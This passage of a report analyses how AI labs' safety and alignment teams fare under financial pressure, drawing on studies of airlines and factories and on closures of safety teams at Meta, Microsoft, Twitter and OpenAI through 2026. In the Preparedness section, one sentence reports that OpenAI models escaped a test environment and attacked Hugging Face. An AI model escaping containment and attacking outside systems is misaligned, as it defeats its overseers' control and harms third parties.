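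DeepMind's safety teams could also shrink even with a full budget, if researchers stopped trusting Google to support their work and left. John Jumper and two other researchers known for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, recently left for Anthropic.

Alphabet's ownership probably protects safety salaries well if revenue growth stops for a year or two. This is a large advantage over OpenAI, which needs new investment just to cover its present costs, but a much smaller one over Anthropic, whose reserve would also last for years. I would not assume that DeepMind's researchers are any less likely than Anthropic's to lose computing time or the freedom to choose long-term projects with no use in products.

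### Meta and xAI

Meta pays for Meta Superintelligence Labs with profits from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in computing for superintelligence, and that "we have the capital from our business to do this." He controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so other investors can't overrule him.

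The lab's computing power depends heavily on Zuckerberg's priorities. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, according to Epoch AI. In mid-2025, by outside estimates, about half of Meta's supply went to frontier AI and half to the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Zuckerberg then promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute" while trying to hire top researchers. In a pause, he could move the chips back to advertising just as quickly, and they would start earning money at once. The number of people working on safety at the lab is unknown, and Olson's estimate did not include Meta. The company has cut safety teams before.

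xAI has already transferred a large share of its computing to Anthropic by agreeing to rent it all of one of its two Memphis data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites had the equivalent of about 550,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The rented site accounts for about 300,000 of these. xAI planned to replace the capacity by expanding the other site, and it had not paused training. But the deal shows how readily a lab's computing can go to a customer who pays more, even a direct competitor.

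SpaceX could afford more safety staff than the two or three people in Olson's estimate. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, three people cost about $3.8 million a year. The rent from Anthropic, at its maximum of $15 billion a year, would be more than 3,500 times that amount.

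## Studies of other industries when money tightens

No frontier lab has yet gone through several years without revenue growth, so the best evidence on how companies treat safety when money is tight comes from other industries. Economists have compared airlines' accidents with their profits, factory injuries with the owners' debts, and technology companies' research with the money they could raise. Companies rarely track safety spending, so most of these studies count accidents, injuries or patents and infer what managers did.

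### Airlines and factories short of cash

US airlines used to have more accidents after less profitable years. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. An accident is expensive and lowers profits in the year it happens, so she compared each year's accidents with the operating margin of the year before:

expected accidents = departures × e^(a + b × last year's margin + other factors)

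The other factors include flight length, the share of foreign routes and the calendar year. Rose estimated b at −0.969, with the margin written as a fraction of revenue. The standard deviation of margins in her sample, a measure of their typical spread, was 7.6 percentage points. An airline with a margin that much higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents the next year (0.969 × 0.076). At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

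This estimate is imprecise because accidents are rare. Each airline in the sample averaged about 1.3 a year, most of them not fatal. But the link became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that the link is explained by some airlines having managers who were bad at both earning profits and preventing accidents.

Rose found the strongest effect at the smaller airlines and no clear effect at the largest. She suggests that large airlines may have had easier access to money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may have supervised them more closely. Frontier labs resemble the large airlines in their access to money. But if supervision kept the large airlines safe, a lab's size would do little to protect alignment research that no inspector checks.

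Newer work on airlines disagrees with Rose about when they are most dangerous. Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Madsen's estimate implies that the most dangerous airline is one with its goal just within reach, while Rose's implies that it is one deep in financial trouble. The two may be compatible, since Rose measured profit itself and Madsen measured the distance from a goal, and an airline that has lost money for years can still be close to a modest goal.

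Factories, shops and warehouses provide a much larger sample. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched US injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points relative to its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this difference disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time.

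Companies with heavy debts may differ from others in ways that affect safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw also examined three events that changed companies' cash for unrelated reasons:

- In 2004, a new law let US companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In late 2007, credit markets froze, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due soon afterward.
- Between 2002 and 2008, the oil price rose from about $25 a barrel to more than $130, which gave oil companies more money for their other businesses.

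In all three cases, injuries fell at companies that gained cash and rose at companies that lost it. A one-standard-deviation change in yearly cash flow changed the injury rate by an estimated 8% to 12%. Each test has weaknesses. The oil test covers only 19 oil companies, and in the credit test the two groups' injury rates were already moving differently before the crisis. But because the three events were unrelated, the tests are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

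Cohn and Wardlaw expected safety spending to be easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. The benefits of long-term alignment research are even slower and harder to measure than those of a machine guard. They also found that a company's market value was about 6.1% lower for each one-standard-deviation rise in its injury rate. If injuries caused even part of that loss, companies short of cash made safety cuts that hurt their own shareholders.

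By contrast, an earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, and that a company can save money in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking any rule an inspector would check. Similarly, a lab could run every test its policy requires but save money by giving researchers less time to study the results.

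Pressure from lenders may explain part of the effect of debt. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain power over how it is run and often press for lower costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that injuries increase after such breaches. Labs that raise most of their money by selling shares are less exposed to this pressure, at least until they borrow more.

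### Companies close to a profit target

Pressure from investors can threaten safety even at a company with plenty of cash. Analysts forecast a listed company's profit per share, and the share price can drop sharply if the company misses the forecast by a cent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found more injuries at companies that met or just beat the forecast than at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. Managers at many of the companies that met or just beat the forecast probably strained to do so.

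*Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, in UCLA Anderson Review, describes Caskey and Ozel's study of 868 US companies between 2002 and 2011. Companies that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents had a median of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the others, a gap of 15% before adjusting for other differences between the companies. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12% in their own summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

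They found signs of two causes. Employees at these companies produced more per person, which suggests they worked faster or longer. Injuries also rose with cuts to discretionary spending, which includes safety training and supervision, but this link is indirect because the accounts don't show how much was cut from safety.

Some companies resisted the pressure better than others. Among those that only just met their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower where unions were strong and 4.8% lower in states where insurance against injuries was expensive. Companies that relied on government contracts also did better, since governments often reject bidders with poor safety records. In each case, someone penalizes the company fairly soon after an injury. Business customers do the same when they cancel a contract after a serious failure of product safeguards, but alignment research has much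 less protection of this kind.

Later studies found similar effects from other kinds of investor pressure. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 article in which injury rates were 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. In a 2022 study, US companies released 15% more toxic material when they were close to their profit forecasts than when they were far from them.

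When private-equity firms bought listed companies and took them off the stock market, injury rates fell over the next two years. Such buyouts usually add a lot of debt, which should have made safety worse, judging by Cohn and Wardlaw's results. Relief from the pressure to meet quarterly forecasts may have mattered more than the debt. The new owners also had a reason to keep a clean safety record, because they planned to sell the companies again.

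Anthropic now faces these forecasts every quarter. OpenAI doesn't, but its funding rounds create similar pressure. If Madsen's study and Caskey and Ozel's are right, safety work is most at risk when a lab could still reach its target by cutting a little more. OpenAI's revenue in November 2026 was about 20% below its internal expectations, perhaps too far for small cuts to make up the difference.

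### Research budgets under pressure

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked 401 finance executives what their company might do if it looked likely to miss a profit target near the end of a quarter. Most admitted that they would cut spending such as research to reach it.

| Share who agreed | Listed companies | Listed technology companies | Unprofitable listed companies | Private companies |
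|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut spending such as research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% | 90.0% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small loss of value | 55.3% | 71.8% | 70.7% | 59.1% |

The answers from private companies suggest that a lab without a stock market listing could also behave this way, though only 46 private companies took part. The figures for technology companies and for unprofitable companies are more worrying for a lab like OpenAI, which is an unprofitable technology company.

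Graham and colleagues also asked executives how likely a company would be to take on a project that returned 16% a year if its capital cost 12%. The average answer was 80% if the company would still exactly meet the analysts' forecast, and 59% if the project would make it miss the forecast by ten cents a share.

The executives were answering about hypothetical cases, and only about one in ten of those approached took part. The first question also grouped research with advertising and maintenance, so an executive who would cut some advertising but no research would still have agreed. But people rarely exaggerate their willingness to do something slightly embarrassing, so the true numbers could be higher.

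Studies of company research budgets are more reassuring. Brown and Petersen's *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing* (2011) covers 1998 to 2002, when technology companies could first sell shares very easily and then hardly at all. Young companies used their cash reserves to reduce the swings in their research spending by about 75%. For example, reserves would have limited what would otherwise have been a 40% cut to about 10%. Companies do this because stopping and restarting research is expensive. Much of the cost of research is pay, and skilled people who leave take their knowledge with them.

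*Financing innovation and growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) found that research spending at young high-tech companies rose and fell with their cash flow and share sales, while spending at mature companies did not. The effect was large enough that changes in the supply of this funding could explain most of the American research boom of the 1990s. Google is a mature company. Anthropic and OpenAI are young, and of the two, only Anthropic has a reserve that could pay for years of steady research.

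These studies measure total research spending, so they would not detect a lab moving people from long-term alignment to capabilities research while keeping its research budget steady.

### After a stock market listing

A company that lists on the stock market raises money it could spend on research, but its own inventions often get worse. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) tests whether listing is the cause by comparing companies that listed with companies that applied to list and then withdrew. Many withdrew because the technology-heavy NASDAQ index happened to fall just after they applied. This made it close to random which companies listed, so the comparison deals with the objection that companies tend to list just after their best invention.

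In *Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), Bernstein compared technology companies that listed on the stock market with ones that stayed private, using a sample of nearly 2,000 companies and about 45,000 patents. He judged a patent's quality by how many later patents cited it. Five years after listing, patent quality at the listed companies was about 40% lower than at the private ones. (His 2011 draft put the fall at 50%.) Inventors at the listed companies were about 18% more likely to leave, and the quality of work by those who stayed fell by 48%. The listed companies made up some of the loss by hiring new inventors and buying other companies, which supplied about 30% of their patents over the five years.

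Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie also found that a successful listing leads more highly paid employees to leave for startups. Safety researchers whose shares have made them rich could do the same. Some might start independent safety groups, which would hurt the lab more than the field. Bernstein (2012) similarly notes in *IPOs and Innovation* that society may benefit when inventors leave to start something new.

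*Financial Dependence and Innovation*, by Acharya and Xu, reaches a more favorable conclusion about listing. In industries that depend on outside money, listed companies produced more and better patents than similar private companies. In industries that fund themselves, listing made no significant difference. Bernstein's method is probably better at separating the effect of listing from differences between the companies that list and those that don't. But few industries have ever depended on outside money as heavily as frontier AI, so Acharya and Xu's result may fit the labs better.

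Patents are also a poor measure of alignment research, because labs mostly publish it or keep it to themselves rather than patenting it. A listed lab would find it harder to replace this work by buying companies, since much of it is experiments on the lab's own unreleased models. Losing a few senior researchers could therefore do more lasting damage than it would at a typical technology company.

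### When a parent's main business suffers

When the oil price collapsed in 1986, oil companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses. *Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont, 1997) found that these businesses cut investment significantly more than the median company in their industries. The cuts fell mainly on businesses that the rest of the company had subsidized the year before. A parent-funded AI lab is in a similar position if it costs more than it earns. A bad year for its parent's online advertising business could shrink the lab's budget even if nothing had gone wrong with AI.

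*Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (Schnure, 1997) disputes the explanation. Schnure, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, examined the figures for Lamont's 26 companies and found that only twelve had cut investment as a company newly short of cash would. Six had more cash coming in than the year before. DuPont, for instance, gained more than $750 million in cash flow and still cut investment by $309 million. Seven others cut investment by far more than they had lost in cash flow. Most of the 26 had ample reserves, and more than half bought back their own shares that year.

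Schnure thinks that managers simply saw fewer projects worth paying for. His figures are persuasive for most of these companies, but they don't suggest that a paused lab's budget would be safe. A parent company rich enough to fund a division can still cut it once its projects look less promising, and a lab's projects may look less promising to the head office when the lab isn't allowed to train its next model.

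Cohn and Wardlaw's oil test comes closest to repeating Lamont's study for safety. When the oil price rose, injuries fell at workplaces that oil companies owned in other industries. Money from a parent company's main business can apparently fund safety in an unrelated one, and presumably that funding can also stop.

Small divisions that are distant from the main business seem to depend more on the rest of the company. *An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies* (Shin and Stulz, 1996) found that investment by a diversified company's smallest division depended significantly on how much cash the other divisions brought in. This dependence was stronger in companies with a lot of debt.

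A parent company can also help. Matvos and Seru (2011), in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, found that American conglomerates moved money between industries in ways that offset trouble in outside financial markets. This fits the other results if a parent can protect a division when investors stop lending or buying shares, but passes on trouble in its own main business. DeepMind would then be safer than OpenAI if investors lost interest in AI labs, and more exposed if people stopped clicking on Google's advertisements.

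A lab may not keep the same parent company over longer periods. Scharfstein (1998) followed 165 conglomerates from 1979 in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*. By 1994, a third had sold their unrelated divisions to concentrate on one business, and slightly more than a third had been bought or, in two cases, liquidated. Those that sold divisions tended to sell the smaller ones. Google is unlikely to sell DeepMind because Google's main products depend on DeepMind's models. An AI lab inside a rocket company looks more like the unrelated divisions that the conglomerates sold.

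Lamont, Shin and Stulz, and Scharfstein mostly measured spending on buildings and equipment, which a company can postpone for a year and then resume. Cuts to a safety team may be harder to reverse, because researchers who leave may not come back.

### What carries over to AI labs

A pause differs from an ordinary bad year mainly because it removes much of the hurry. Evidence from metal mines suggests that hurry can do more harm than a lack of money. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used swings in world metal prices, which a single mine can't control. When prices rose, American mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules, although they were earning more. An hour spent on safety costs a mine more in lost sales when its metal is worth more. Events that only brought in extra cash reduced injuries, much as Cohn and Wardlaw would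 predict, but this effect was generally weaker than the effect of each hour being worth more.

A lab in a race is like a mine when prices are high. Every engineer or chip it assigns to alignment research could have sped up the next release. During a pause, there is less other work for those engineers and chips. A growth stall without a pause instead increases the pressure to release, because money is short and a better model is the obvious way to start growing again.

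A stall is probably more dangerous to safety work than a pause that loses the same revenue. The pause's advantage is smaller if the lab can rent its idle chips to rivals. It may also be brief if the lab knows when it can restart, because managers may be hurrying again months before that date to prepare the next training run.

Safety researchers are also harder to replace than most of the workers in these studies, so cutting them is a poor way to save money temporarily. Suppose, for illustration, that severance costs a lab three months of a researcher's pay, and finding and training a replacement later costs nine months' pay. Dismissing the researcher then saves money only if the lab can do without one for more than a year. Brown and Petersen explain steady research budgets with the same reasoning. It applies only if the lab expects to refill the position, and managers who regard alignment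 research as optional may never plan to.

High pay and scarce skills give safety researchers some of the power that unions have in factories. They can threaten to leave, and some could leave publicly, which would embarrass a lab that markets itself as careful. However, unions negotiate for thousands of people and can stop production, while a few hundred researchers can't stop a lab from selling its existing models. Their influence also depends on other employers wanting to hire them, and fewer would in an industry-wide slump.

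The size of the effect would be harder to estimate. Most of the increases in accidents and injuries are between 5% and 15%, but managers may have cut safety budgets by more or less than that, because a small cut in the wrong place can cause many injuries and a large cut to a useless training program may cause none. A lab that cuts alignment research may also get no warning comparable to a factory's injury count.

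The shocks in these studies were also much smaller than the ones a lab might face. In the earlier example of a pause in which Anthropic loses half its revenue, its first-year shortfall is $60 billion on sales of $34 billion, which would take its margin from about −3% to −176%. Rose's formula would turn that fall into more than five times as many accidents, but the fall is roughly 23 times the standard deviation of airline margins in her sample, so the result is not a reliable forecast. The airline and factory studies are a reasonable guide to what managers do when a target is slightly out of reach or a loan is expensive. They contain very little information about a company that has lost half its revenue but has the cash to keep operating.

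## What happened to safety teams in past cost cuts and reorganizations

Since 2022, several technology companies have closed or shrunk safety teams, and press reports on some of these cases show whether people lost their jobs or moved within the company. The teams at Meta, Microsoft and Twitter mostly dealt with harmful posts or the ethics of new products, which is closer to product safeguards than to long-term alignment research. OpenAI's teams did more of the kind of work that a pause in revenue growth might threaten, but its revenue was growing each time it closed or reorganized one.

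### A test for bias against safety

A company that closes a safety team has not necessarily treated safety worse than its other work. A simple ratio helps to check:

relative cut = share of safety jobs cut ÷ share of all jobs cut

A result of 1 means the company cut safety in proportion to everything else, and a result above 1 means it cut safety by a larger proportion. The calculation must include all of the company's safety staff, not just the team in the news. Suppose a company has ten safety teams of ten people each and cuts a tenth of all its jobs. If it closes one safety team and leaves the other nine unchanged, the press will report that it eliminated a safety team, but the relative cut is 1.

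### Meta

Meta came close to a growth stall in 2022. Its reported revenue fell 1% to $116.6 billion, though it would have risen 4% at the previous year's exchange rates. Costs rose 23%, and operating profit fell from about $47 billion to $29 billion.

Meta announced about 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and more the next spring. The cuts totaled 21,000, according to *Elon Musk says ‘babies got thrown out with the bathwater’* (Pringle, 2023). That was about 24% of the roughly 86,500 people Meta employed at the end of 2022. With $29 billion in profit, Meta could have kept them all. Anthropic's large reserve therefore does not rule out layoffs if its managers decide that costs have grown too fast.

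Some of the people Meta laid off worked in trust and safety, the teams that deal with abuse, scams and other harmful content. Meta didn't publish how many, so it is impossible to calculate what share of those teams was cut.

Meta's Responsible AI team, which worked on problems such as bias in AI systems, shrank during the layoffs but survived them. Meta broke it up in November 2023, when managers wanted more people for fast-growing generative AI products, and moved most of its members to the group building those products. Revenue growth had recovered by then. Meta (2024) reported that revenue grew 16% in 2023 and 25% in the last quarter of the year.

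Meta made further cuts in October 2025, again while revenue was growing quickly. It eliminated about 600 jobs in its AI division but spared the new group developing its most capable models. Around the same time, it cut staff who reviewed new products for privacy and other risks, and replaced part of their work with automated checks. Meta had promised US regulators in 2019 that it would carry out privacy reviews, so a legal duty to do safety work doesn't necessarily protect the jobs of the people who do it.

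### Microsoft

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023 as part of 10,000 layoffs, roughly 5% of its workforce, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*. The company's revenue in the last quarter of 2022 was only 2% higher than a year earlier.

The team's engineers, designers and philosophers helped product groups apply Microsoft's principles for responsible AI. It had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and most of the others moved to jobs elsewhere in Microsoft. About five months later, the company laid off the remaining members.

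The October transfers saved no salaries, so a shortage of money doesn't explain them. In a recorded meeting, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that senior executives wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". When Microsoft relaunched its search engine, Bing, with AI a few months later, it told investors that each percentage point of the market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year. Time had become more valuable to Microsoft, which gave it a reason to neglect safety, much as metal mines became more dangerous when prices rose.

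The layoffs in March are harder to interpret. The 100% cut to the team was 20 times the company-wide cut of 5%, but Microsoft also had an Office of Responsible AI and other groups working on responsible AI. If at least 140 people at Microsoft did this work and it dismissed only the team's seven members, it cut 5% of them or less, which is a relative cut of 1 or less. Microsoft told Platformer that its overall investment in responsibility work was increasing. That may be true, but it gave no figures.

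Keeping a team also doesn't ensure that managers will follow its advice. In 2022, Microsoft's ethics team warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could closely imitate living artists, and suggested blocking requests that used their names. Employees say Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting this suggestion or the team's other main one. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

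### Twitter

Twitter was in far worse financial trouble. Elon Musk took over in October 2022, using loans that added $1.5 billion a year in interest, while advertising revenue was falling. By his account, the company had only enough cash for four months. Layoffs and resignations then reduced the workforce from about 7,800 to 1,500 by April 2023, according to Fortune (2023).

Twitter is the only one of these companies with good enough figures to calculate a relative cut. The company, by then renamed X, told Australia's online safety regulator that it had 279 engineers working on trust and safety when Musk took over and 55 at the end of May 2023. That 80% fall nearly matches the 81% fall in staff across the whole company, so the relative cut was almost exactly 1. The total number of trust and safety workers, most of them outside contractors, fell by only about 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849. The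 engineers are the better comparison because Musk's company-wide numbers probably leave out contractors.

A proportional cut can still do a lot of damage. Twitter lost about four fifths of its safety engineers but not four fifths of its users, so each remaining engineer had far more to cover. A paused lab would have a similar problem. The models it still sold would need about as much filtering and monitoring as before, even if other departments needed fewer people, so cutting every team by the same percentage would leave its safeguards understaffed. Pringle reports that Musk later admitted Twitter had dismissed some people it should have kept.

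The cuts did improve Twitter's finances. Musk said in April 2023 that the company was roughly breaking even. The cuts had this effect partly because staff were a large share of Twitter's costs, which they are not at a frontier lab.

### OpenAI's closed teams, 2024 to early 2026

OpenAI closed three teams that worked on safety or its public mission between May 2024 and February 2026, while its revenue was growing fast. There is little sign that it did so to save money. Some team members resigned, and most of the others moved to different teams.

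Superalignment, the most important of the three, did long-term alignment research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI set it up in 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and the remaining researchers joined other teams. Leike said that disagreements with management had reached a breaking point and that safety had taken a back seat, according to The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024).

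Resignations probably did more harm to this work than the reorganization. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. By August 2024, about 16 remained. Kokotajlo thought the others had given up one by one, and said that people focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized". He had quit because he lost confidence in the company, so he was not a neutral witness, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. But nearly half the group left without any layoffs, a larger percentage than Meta lost in its company-wide cuts.

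In October 2024, OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, a team that advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned (CNBC, *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor resigns*, 2024). The team's work was closer to policy than to technical research. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year after Brundage, according to a Gizmodo timeline.

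The third closure came in February 2026, when OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist. Achiam said the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

It is unclear how much alignment research OpenAI lost when it disbanded Mission Alignment. Gizmodo treats the team as the apparent successor to Superalignment, and *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the team's purpose was to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But Platformer describes a team that promoted OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, so its work may have been mostly communication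 and advice. Either way, seven people are only 3.5% of the roughly 200 safety staff that Olson estimated OpenAI had a month later.

Several other people left labs around this time for reasons that had little to do with budgets. The OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. In January, OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed a planned adult mode for the chatbot. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. At Anthropic, whose revenue was growing even faster, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned with a letter about constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

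Safety work can also lose time without losing staff, and headcounts would not show that loss. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing of new models from months to days, which would be a serious cut if the report is accurate. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson referred it to the company's updated rules for testing.

### The Preparedness dispute

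OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed safeguards to prevent one. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, and different people were responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The timing looked bad because OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

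OpenAI said that it had not disbanded its Preparedness team. Its spokesperson said the team had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the original claim and said it understood the only change to be that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Scandinaro had joined from Anthropic in February and was now studying the implications of self-improving AI. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its article on August 18.

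In both accounts, several people divide the work by subject and nobody holds Scandinaro's old job. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Neither describes a cut in staff or computing time, so the episode is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety budget.

OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the newly named vice president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo seen by WIRED that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which increased the demands on safety. That is a reasonable argument for having safety and research teams work closely together, but the new structure also means that the people who judge whether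 a model is too dangerous answer to someone responsible for research progress.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left during the July reorganization, and Jain replaced him temporarily. Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, both former leaders of safety teams, also left that month. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. But OpenAI also lost commercial leaders. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy among those who had recently left. One of its sources described the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was targeting safety staff, though losing four senior people in about two months must have disrupted the safety teams' work.

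### Was the stock listing responsible?

Press reports linked the Preparedness changes to OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. According to Engadget's original article, the company described them as part of "streamlining" before the listing, and Altman had asked employees to spend less time on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. OpenAI had already closed Sora, its app for making videos.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a different reason. He said that more advanced models needed stronger safeguards and that the new structure would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Companies often describe reorganizations this way, but his explanation fits the absence of layoffs better than cost-cutting does, because moving people between teams saves almost no money.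 OpenAI's annualized revenue had also reached about $40 billion, up more than 66% since the end of 2025.

The planned listing could still have mattered, because a company about to sell shares has reasons to simplify its structure and concentrate on products that investors understand, even if this saves little money. But there is no public evidence that Altman considered catastrophic-risk testing a side quest. The Next Web raises the possibility only as an implication of the restructuring. The listing better explains the closure of Sora, which used expensive computing and competed with ChatGPT for attention.

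### Safety staff inside other teams

There is a good case for spreading safety staff among the teams that build models. A central safety team may write careful warnings that nobody acts on, because its members don't control the engineering. Someone who works with the engineers can find problems earlier and help fix them. Many security departments have moved this way for the same reason, according to The Next Web. In August, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model because of the model's dangerous hacking abilities, which shows the company could still act on a warning after the reported changes.

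Spreading people out also has drawbacks. A model might be only moderately dangerous in biology and in hacking but much more dangerous when someone combines the two. A group that sees all the test results is more likely to notice this. A central team also makes it clear who should have raised the alarm. Under OpenAI's arrangement, that person could be Jain, if the subject leaders do report to her.

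Montgomery made much the same case for spreading people out at Microsoft in 2022. He told the ethics team that it was not disappearing, and that more of its work would happen inside product teams. The central group lasted about five more months. The employees who had moved may have kept doing useful ethics work, but their new managers were under pressure to release products quickly.

This arrangement probably suits product safeguards better than long-term alignment research. A team that sells a coding assistant has its own reason to keep someone who stops the assistant from writing malware, but much less reason to keep someone who studies whether a future model might deceive its developers. If revenue growth stopped, the team's manager could reassign that researcher to work on the next release without closing a team or dismissing anyone.

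Moving safety staff into product teams would also make cuts to safety work harder for outsiders to detect. Suppose a lab has 200 people in safety teams and moves 100 of them into product teams. Under the Future of Life Institute's rule of counting people by their main team, its safety headcount halves immediately, even if everyone keeps doing the same work. If those 100 people later stop doing safety work, the headcount doesn't change.

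### When people lost their jobs and when they moved

| Case | Revenue at the time | People affected | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, company-wide, 2022–2023 | Down 1% in 2022 | 21,000, including an unknown number of safety staff | Lost their jobs |
| Twitter's safety engineers, 2022–2023 | Falling | 224 fewer engineers | Lost their jobs or quit |
| Microsoft ethics and society, October 2022 | Growing slowly | All but about 7 of the team | Mostly moved |
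| Microsoft ethics and society, March 2023 | Growing slowly | About 7 | Lost their jobs |
| Meta Responsible AI, November 2023 | Growing fast | Unknown | Mostly moved |
| OpenAI Superalignment, May 2024 | Growing fast | Unknown; about 14 left AGI safety work as a whole | Leaders resigned, others moved or resigned |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Growing fast | Unknown | Leader resigned, others moved |
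| Meta risk review, October 2025 | Growing fast | Unknown | Lost their jobs |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Growing fast | 7 | Moved |
| OpenAI Preparedness, July 2026 (disputed) | Growing fast | Unknown | Leader changed jobs, no known layoffs |

Companies reorganized safety teams in good years and bad, but people were more likely to lose their jobs when revenue was weak. One likely reason is that a fast-growing company has plenty of vacancies. When OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, it could easily find work for seven people. A company with a hiring freeze has fewer open jobs, so the same reorganization is more likely to end in layoffs. Ten cases are too few to be confident about this, and Meta's risk reviewers are an exception.

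Transfers can also hurt safety work, since researchers who change teams may stop doing it. In most of these cases, outsiders don't know what people worked on afterward. Someone who left Superalignment for another OpenAI team might have continued the same experiments, worked on misuse filters or helped make models more capable. Only the last would clearly shrink the safety budget, but a move to misuse filters would also take a researcher away from long-term alignment research.

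These cases are also a poor guide to how often safety teams shrink, because the press rarely reports growth. DeepMind's main alignment team grew during Alphabet's job cuts in 2023, but its researchers didn't say so publicly until the following year. After all three closures at OpenAI, Olson estimated that the company had about 200 safety staff, far more than someone who followed only the closures might have expected. But those 200 may mostly work on product safeguards, so long-term alignment research could still have shrunk.

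A lab that doesn't replace safety researchers who resign, or gives its safety team less computing time, can reduce its safety work for months before outsiders notice. The public record probably exaggerates how often companies close safety teams relative to how often they expand them, and also misses some of the gradual cuts that would be most likely during a long stall in revenue growth.

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all reorganized safety staff around faster releases or a growing product, and a pause would ease the pressure to do this. But a paused lab would have fewer vacancies, so if its managers closed a safety team, more of the team's members might lose their jobs.

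## OpenAI's training pause of August 2026

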